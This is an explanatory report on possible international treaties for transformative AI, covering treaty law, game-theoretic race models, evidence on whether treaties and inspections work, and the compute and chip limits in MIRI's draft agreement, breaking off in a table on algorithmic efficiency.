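# International agreements that could govern transformative AI, and the values each protects or weakens

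## What an AI treaty does and which values it affects

International agreements on transformative AI are written commitments between states about how anyone may build, use or share the most capable AI systems. Transformative AI means AI able to change economies, science or military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Proposals include a cap on the size of training runs, a laboratory run jointly by several states, and looser arrangements such as warning channels and common standards.

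No treaty in force in December 2026 limits the training of advanced AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) says Britain could still help to secure global guardrails against loss of control through its G20 presidency, provided the United States and China join. The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, it makes exceptions for national security and excludes most research on unreleased systems.

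Treaty drafts on AI use a few technical terms, including "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, likewise defines frontier AI relative to the most advanced models of the day. This is awkward for drafters because a duty attached to "the frontier" covers different systems every year.

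Treaty drafters can count compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips running for twice as long would reach the same total. *Article II* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty measures both training and post-training (the further adjustment of a model after its main training) in this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines FLOP limits with the tracking of AI chips. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. FLOP do not measure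 how dangerous a model is, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the general rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title, so a treaty may be called a "convention", "protocol" or "agreement".

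A treaty usually becomes binding in steps. Negotiators agree on the text, and representatives sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, as major ones normally do, signing does not yet commit a state to its terms. But the signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. A state that signed a treaty capping AI training, then rushed to complete an enormous training run before the cap took effect, would arguably breach that duty, and a careful draft would say so explicitly.

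Ratification is the formal act by which a state becomes bound by a treaty it has signed. This step gives a government time to seek domestic approval and pass the laws it will need, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. The duties start when the treaty enters into force. Most treaties set their own condition for entry into force, often a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by particular kinds of state. If a treaty sets no condition, every negotiating state must consent first. In late October 2026, the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, the European Union's, and no date of entry into force, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

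An AI training limit that took effect once any thirty states ratified it might not bind any state that has a frontier developer. If the treaty instead required both the United States and China to ratify, either could prevent it from taking effect.

A treaty in force generally binds only its parties, the states that have consented to be bound. An outside state takes on a duty only if it accepts that duty in writing, or if the rule becomes customary law that applies to states generally. This seriously limits any AI agreement, because a data centre can be built wherever there is power and a willing government. MIRI's draft shows one way to handle this. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories would not have to enforce the ban on superintelligence against non-signatories, but they would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce it against them.

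Companies are not parties either, so a state has to control the developers on its territory through its own law. Under the United Nations convention, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. A government that ratified a training limit would therefore be responsible for a private training run that broke the limit, even if it had no legal power to stop the run.

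Unless its text says otherwise, a treaty does not cover acts that were over before it entered into force, so a ban on large training runs would not apply to a run completed the month before. States may also attach reservations, which are statements that exclude or change a provision as it applies to them, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation conflicts with the treaty's purpose. A treaty that depends on inspections should probably forbid reservations to its inspection article.

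A declaration is usually not a treaty. According to the United Nations guide, states often choose the word because they do not intend to create binding duties. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 62 states, the African Union and the European Union signed a declaration listing six priorities for further work. Bruun and colleagues record that China signed and that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A signatory that ignores such a list may be embarrassed but breaks no treaty. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to create legal duties, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China, for example, is a treaty.

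### Why states might want one

Developers can promise restraint without a treaty, and some have begun to discuss it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the idea but objects that voluntary limits give an advantage to whoever ignores them, among countries as well as companies.

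Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make this objection precise. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

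If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the security dilemma between states in these terms: each has a reason to arm whatever the others do, all would gain from mutual restraint, and no authority above them exists to enforce a bargain.

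A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs in this table, but a penalty for breaking it can. A state gains 1 point by cheating while its partner shows restraint (4 instead of 3), so the expected penalty must exceed 1 point to deter cheating. If the other side would detect cheating only half the time, the penalty must exceed 2 points. Weaker monitoring therefore requires harsher penalties, and states may be unwilling to threaten them or may not believe the threat.

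The first table also assumes that winning the race alone is the best outcome. If a state that rushes ahead could lose control of its system or provoke an attack, an unsafe win is worth less, say 2 instead of 4.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by restraining if B restrains (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, because neither state can gain by switching alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same structure in a different way, by raising the value of cooperation on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence both reduce the risks of a race.

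Whether restraint is A's better choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to restrain. If p is that probability, restraining gives A an expected payoff of 3p and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half. If the unsafe win is worth 2.5 instead of 2, p must be above two thirds. If it is worth 3 or more, no amount of trust is enough, because racing gives A at least as much as restraining even if B is certain to restrain.

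Inspection can raise A's estimate of p by providing evidence that B is complying. It can also improve A's worst case by giving early warning. If A would discover that B is racing soon enough to get a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, restraint becomes worthwhile once p passes one third. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the related point that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, since any adjustment that solves the dilemma also solves the stag hunt.

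Which table describes the real situation depends on what governments believe about the danger, and both must believe in it to avoid a race. If A thinks it can win safely and still values a lone win at 4, A will race whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will race too, however frightened it is. *Against racing to AGI* is therefore optimistic only on the condition that the leading nations come to understand the risks.

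The payoffs in all these models are assumed rather than measured, and the conclusions depend on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which the unsafe move earns more in every round. It earns 2.4 rather than 1 if the other player is safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the other is unsafe. With no risk of disaster, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so a treaty would have nothing to fix. But unsafe play accumulates a risk of losing the winnings. Once that risk can exceed about 13 percent, two safe players do better overall, although the unsafe move still looks better in each round. A government that judges the race one step at a time could therefore miss the benefit of both sides playing safe.

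### Six values and the question for each

A treaty that secured mutual restraint could still be a bad one. The tables show the payoffs to two governments but leave out their citizens, their researchers and all other states. The six values below cover most of what they omit, and each comes with a question to ask about a draft treaty.

- Security is protection from catastrophe and war, including accidents with AI systems that nobody can control. Does the clause lower the chance of either? Some well-meant clauses could raise it, for example a distant start date that gives every developer a reason to rush before the limit applies.
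- Openness is the freedom to study AI and to share the results. What may people still research, publish and release? MIRI's proposal would preserve access to current, safe applications but outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. An ordinary user might notice little change, while some researchers would have to stop work.
- Accountability means that those who take decisions under the treaty have to answer for them. Who can challenge those who decide? Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, AI development that exceeds the limits without the treaty body's authorisation is presumed to aim at superintelligence, and the body's own activities may extend the list of dangerous work. A laboratory accused under such a clause would need somewhere to appeal.
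- Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own affairs. What may it no longer decide alone? The United States told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that centralised control of AI would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses, as Bruun and colleagues report. Every treaty gives up some freedom of action, but a state that accepts a fixed limit knows what it has given up. One that lets an agency revise the limit later does not.
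- Fairness between states concerns the division of gains and burdens. Who gets the benefits, and who bears the limits? The UN's new scientific panel on AI will have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. That gives poorer states a voice in the panel's reports, but no chips and no access to models.
- Privacy and civil liberty protect individuals from surveillance and from interference with lawful speech and association. Who is watched, by whom, and what may the watchers do with what they learn?

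These questions apply to what a clause would make people do. For example, a preamble that praises openness doesn't change what a researcher is free to publish, but a licensing rule in an annex may restrict it. It also helps to ask the questions clause by clause, because a single clause can do well on one question and badly on another.

A treaty clause could let international inspectors enter any large data centre at two days' notice and read the records of every job its chips have run. This would serve security, because a state would find it harder to hide a forbidden training run, and its rivals would have better grounds for restraint. But the same data centre may also process medical files, private messages and journalists' work. Records of those jobs could reveal who used the data centre's services and when, and perhaps what they asked for. If the host government received copies, it would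 gain a new way to watch its own citizens.

The clause could even weaken security if an inspector copied a dangerous model's parameters and passed them on. A drafter could restrict inspectors to counting chips and measuring electricity use. That would protect the patients and the journalists much better, but inspectors cannot tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same machines by counting chips alone.

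## What earlier treaties show about when agreements work

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. The broadest attempt is a synthesis of earlier studies that Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended results and that only those on trade and finance consistently succeeded.

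### What treaties achieve on average

The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties among more than two countries. About 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The researchers converted every outcome to a common statistical scale so they could compare changes in trade with changes in child labour, then averaged the results by field. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average.

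Some earlier treaties did harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them. An AI agreement that gave its signatories a reputation for responsibility without checking their compliance would encourage the same behaviour.

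Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was including an enforcement clause. Such a clause lets a court, committee or other authority impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The researchers had planned the comparison by enforcement mechanism in advance, in the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that they picked a chance pattern out of many.

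These results do not justify giving up on inspectors to focus on penalties. The synthesis left out treaties between two states, so it offers little evidence about the two-party arms agreements of the Cold War or a possible agreement between the United States and China. Oversight in a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads governments' reports on themselves, which is very different from inspecting a data centre in person. Penalties also become less effective when monitoring is weak, as in the prisoner's dilemma above.

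Governments also have to enforce penalty clauses. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to accuse others of violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, drafters should ask whether a penalty starts automatically or depends on a government taking a political risk.

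Smaller negotiating forums also did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries. This may be because bargaining among many governments weakens the text, or because small groups contain states that already agree. A small forum for AI would raise a fairness problem, since the excluded states would live with the limits, or with the dangers, without having had a say.

The synthesis found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier takes this as a sign that the negotiations themselves change behaviour, through public attention and contact between governments. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change course.

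### The states that would have complied anyway

Almost every study of treaties faces what researchers call the selection problem, which is that apparent treaty effects may only reflect what states already wanted. Suppose that ten states out of a hundred want a nuclear bomb. If the other ninety join a treaty against the bomb and the ten stay out, every new nuclear power will be a non-member, and the treaty will look perfectly effective even though it changed nothing. Simmons, a political scientist at Harvard, describes this as a worry about treaty research, the most common one, and also argues that joining a treaty raises a government's reputational stake in keeping its word.

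The best-studied case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In 1963, when four states had the bomb, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 would have it in the 1970s. Nine have it now. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the dispute over how much credit the treaty deserves. Optimists say that inspections discourage cheating by exposing it. Pessimists say that the treaty does not constrain its members, because the states that join already had little interest in the bomb.

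Statistical studies had not settled whether the NPT reduces proliferation. Of thirteen studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the selection problem, which is that states with less interest in nuclear weapons may be more likely to join. They used a number of variables to estimate how likely each state was to ratify in a given year, then matched cases with similar estimates in which one state had joined and the other had not. States equally likely to join should have a similar interest in nuclear weapons, so any remaining difference in their behaviour probably comes from the treaty.

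In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members and about 11 percent of the members would start a weapons programme.

The result depends on the quality of the matching. Governments that want a bomb hide the fact, so no list of variables fully captures their intentions. Researchers also have to guess when secret programmes began and ended, and so few states have built the bomb that recoding one or two cases can change a finding. However, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks indicated that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever prove the point.

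An individual treaty can work even if the average effect of treaties is near zero. The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates the finding on enforcement because it has no penalty mechanism. Other states imposed penalties outside the treaty, through sanctions on Iran and Israeli air strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. CSIS argues that the treaty helped by giving governments information on when to act.

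### Why a state may fear inspectors even if it complies

Inspection might help rivals limit their arms, but they rarely accept it. Militaries consumed about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, and two rivals who both held back could save money and keep the same balance of power. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspection because inspectors see too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also teach the visitor how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove this fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

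Their model has a state A that monitors and a state B that might arm. In each period B can make a secret effort to arm, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes visible at once. If the effort has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Let G be what B would gain by becoming armed. Let S be the saving that a deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most that A can offer B as a reward for compliance. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, B has no reason to cheat when

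[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an effort to arm costs 1, has a 20 percent chance of success, and is worth 20 if it succeeds, while the deal saves 5. The expected gain from cheating is then 3, so cheating must be discovered at least 60 percent of the time. B succeeds in 20 percent of cases, and success reveals the cheating. To reach 60 percent, A has to detect half of the efforts that have not yet succeeded.

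That is the minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the more A learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point A would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal, and B knows this. If the maximum is below the minimum, no level of monitoring suits both sides and they will not agree. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can open up enough to reassure A without losing anything.

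Coe and Vaynman examined three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could watch from a distance.

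This evidence rests on the authors' reading of what officials believed, and a government may complain of spying when it dislikes an agreement for other reasons. Still, the trade-off is hard to dismiss because the pattern appears across such different periods. Politics can also affect this trade-off. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a change of leader or social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes arms control possible between adversaries.

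The severity of the trade-off depends on what an agreement limits and what is nearby. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are usually large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring a country's military bases. Turning the material into a weapon is a small activity that a state can hide at many bases, so banning that step alone would require much more intrusive visits. Inspections also pose less of a security risk where civilian firms own the sites and the press already reports freely.

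A data centre that a company runs for commercial customers is close to this easier case, but one that also serves an intelligence agency is not. A treaty could require states to keep secret military work out of the facilities that inspectors enter. Inspectors would then learn less about that work, but a state could hide a forbidden training run in a building closed to them.

### Technology that serves armies and economies alike

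Almost all military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited only some of it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, rivals must monitor each other more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

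They coded 24 technologies on both variables. Some technologies changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States agreed limits with few difficulties over monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
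| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States agreed limits in some cases, with narrow bans or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970. States agreed almost no limits. |

A technology can move between the cells, as missiles did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

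Talks on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, made little progress, even as the United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile agreement in June 1979. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but could not devise a way for the Soviets to verify this. This comparison is probably the best evidence for the theory, because bad relations between the superpowers cannot explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other stalled.

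Coding the 29 cases involves judgement, and several neither support nor contradict the theory. Only two fall in the category with the best prospects for agreement. Vaynman and Volpe also hold other factors equal, although a shared fear or a change of government might matter more than the technology in a particular negotiation.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe place it in the worst cell, which they call the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from outside, and telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. AI is also spreading into so many weapons and products that states would hesitate to grant such access. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, for example by agreeing on forbidden actions. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was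 done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a response could come far too late for a system that nobody can control.

Their argument, however, concerns agreements that ban military uses and permit civilian ones. A cap on all very large training runs would not need that distinction, because an army and a drug company would face the same limit. Inspectors would instead have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted use of the same machines, such as answering customers' questions.

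Supporters of such a cap also have a second reply: AI depends on chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few firms make the most advanced ones. A state would find it harder to conceal a hundred thousand chips than a new piece of software. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, so the data cannot test this reply. They note that most of the excluded technologies would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no international agreement has limited them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting them.

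Nuclear inspectors can identify weapons-grade uranium by measuring whether it is enriched above 90 percent. AI inspectors would have a harder task, because a count of chips shows only how large a training run could be. They would also need some view of the work being done on the chips, which risks disclosing sensitive information. It seems they could still verify limits on AI without exposing too much if large runs need a small number of large sites and if inspectors can check the size of a run without learning much else. It is unclear whether engineers can meet the last condition.

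### Two conventions, with and without inspectors

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons look like a test of what inspection adds. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process. Members volunteer information and consult each other about suspicions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons on a large scale, in breach of the convention, and that the world learned of it from defectors.

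The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its staff carry out routine inspections and verify that members destroy their declared stocks. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also request a challenge inspection. The suspected state may not refuse the inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notification.

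Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons and failed to comply with the inspectors. As a penalty, the convention's members suspended some of its rights and privileges. The inspectorate's investigations gave other states an official basis for a response, which the members of the biological convention never had in the Soviet case. But the investigations did not stop the Syrian government, which was fighting for survival and willing to accept so mild a penalty.

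Inspectors may not explain all of the difference in how well the biological and chemical weapons conventions have worked. Biological agents are microscopic, laboratories use them for many peaceful purposes, and much of the economy uses biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953 onwards. Chemical weapons have a narrower military role, so inspectors learn less about the rest of an army. The selection problem therefore applies to treaty clauses as well as to members, because states accept inspectors where they can tolerate inspection. Nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme.

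Commercial secrets mattered in both cases. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect theirs, and the chemical convention went ahead. The United States rejected a proposed verification method for the biological convention partly to protect proprietary information. AI developers guard their training methods at least as closely, so drafters should expect the same objection and prepare an answer before negotiations begin.

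### Lessons from five security agreements

Wasil and colleagues studied these two conventions alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. They conclude that verification is essential. This does not necessarily contradict the 2022 synthesis, in which oversight clauses made no difference, because Wasil and colleagues looked only at security agreements on dangerous technology, where inspectors search for hidden objects. Their sample is also small, has no comparison group and leaves out failed negotiations, so it offers evidence of what matters but not of how much.

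An agreement's voting rules affect whether it can keep up with technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and other states have accused Russia of blocking updates to its lists of controlled goods. Consensus protects each member's sovereignty, but in a field that changes every few months, it also lets one member make the rules obsolete by refusing to agree to updates.

The IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and all members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. An AI body built this way would give the leading AI states a reason to join and other regions a say, but it would also fix today's ranking of AI states in the treaty. Both the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate help members with peaceful uses of the technology, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe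 applications.

Their cases also show informants exposing secret weapons programmes, a pattern they do not list among their lessons. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, and an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before IAEA inspectors documented it. Coe and Vaynman add that important parts of Iraq's weapons programmes came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Researchers know about these violations because people disclosed them, so they cannot tell how many others stayed hidden. Even so, a treaty on AI would be stronger if it protected employees who report a forbidden project. Such a clause would serve accountability as well as security, and unlike an inspection, it would not give a rival access to the building.

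### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Much of the most encouraging evidence comes from nuclear weapons, but AI differs from them in ways that matter to a drafter, including who has an interest in compliance. Optimists about the Non-Proliferation Treaty believe that nuclear power plant operators press their governments to obey it because a violation would disrupt their business. By contrast, frontier AI companies would have reason to oppose a cap on training, since it would restrict what they compete to do, and they would have the money and expertise to lobby against it. A treaty could change this by making something they need, such as a supply of chips, depend on their government's compliance.

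Coe and Vaynman's model implies that private ownership has an advantage for inspection. Inspectors in a commercial data centre may see trade secrets, but they are less likely to see war plans. This advantage shrinks as armed forces rent computing power from the same companies.

Software is also harder to remove than uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, investigators found about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in Iraq, and the IAEA later oversaw the dismantling of the nuclear programme. A trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied without depleting the original, and no inspector can certify that a deleted model has no copy elsewhere. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot be recalled at all. An AI treaty therefore has to act mostly before or during training, when a project still needs a large amount of hardware. Acting this early places a heavier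 burden on openness, because the rules will restrict some research that would have proved harmless.

The speed of technical change may be the hardest difference to address in a treaty on AI. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb, and that figure has remained useful for decades. A limit in FLOP would go out of date sooner, because training methods keep improving. Institutions also adapt slowly. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA took six years, longer than the time since ChatGPT's release, to strengthen its inspections through the Additional Protocol, which it approved in 1997.

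Faster progress also makes cheating more attractive while an agreement is in force. In the example with invented numbers, B's secret effort had a 20 percent chance of success and A had to detect half of the efforts that had not yet succeeded. If a better method raises the chance of success to 25 percent, A has to detect about 73 percent of them, even though the inspections have not changed.

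## Choosing a limit or halt on AI training

A limit on AI training sets a maximum size for any training run. It becomes a halt when the maximum is below what the leading developers already use, so that nobody may train a more capable general model until the parties raise the limit. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most complete draft agreement for a halt, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

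MIRI argues that developers are unlikely to learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. A government could support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or war, but one that thinks extinction is unlikely will probably find the terms far too strict. MIRI describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

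### What the MIRI draft requires

Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will meet that definition, so the later articles limit things that inspectors can count.

Article III puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and may admit other members later. A Coalition Technical Body under the council tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits.

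Article IV contains the limits on training:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the draft bans post-training. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so developers could not keep improving today's models on a large scale.
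- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training altogether.

Article V requires states to register every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, and house it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. States have 120 days to find and register their clusters and must update the register at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, but may have to move a small cluster to a larger data centre and use it remotely.

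Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the data centre. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and the council may cap yearly production. Article VII lets inspectors check what registered chips are doing. If inspectors cannot tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body decides which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Article IX requires each state to create or empower an agency to enforce these rules. Articles X to XII deal with short-notice inspections, disputes and action against violators. Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the limits need to change, and the last two articles cover amendment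 and withdrawal.

People could still use existing AI models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement took effect. Anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities. The technical body could authorise training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception.

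### The limits in chips and days

The limits are easier to judge as amounts of hardware and time. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen of them take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP. The last row of the table shows a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2025.

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
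| 10²³ FLOP (post-training banned above this) | 6 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (all training banned above this) | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,500 years | 40 years | 4 years |

The cluster limit reinforces the training ban. A group with 16 unregistered chips would need five years to break the ban, and its hardware would be old by then. MIRI assumes faster chips, running at half their theoretical speed in a less precise number format, and calculates that training would take 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴ FLOP.

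The post-training limit fits the registration threshold less well. Anyone may own sixteen chips without registering them, and those chips could exceed the limit in six months, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. A group could therefore exceed the limit by post-training an open-weight model on hardware that no inspector visits.

The training ban sets its limit far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. About 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times the limit, and those of 2026 are probably larger. Models trained within the limit would still be better than models of the same size from a few years ago, because training methods have improved.

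MIRI set the limit this low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A low limit also provides a margin against cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites can reliably find facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more, but might miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month, but it would need 40 years to match the largest training runs of 2025 with the same methods.

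### Why a fixed limit weakens

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. MIRI uses a historical estimate of a threefold gain each year. At that rate, after three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 27 times as many operations (3 × 3 × 3), or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with today's methods.

The true rate is uncertain, and the estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) range from 3 to 60 times a year. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone produced a 7.2-fold saving. The table compares both ends of Barnett's range with a much slower rate, for the case where restrictions on research work well.

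| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys after three years, in today's FLOP | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP buys as much as 5 × 10²⁶ does today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 34 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 years |

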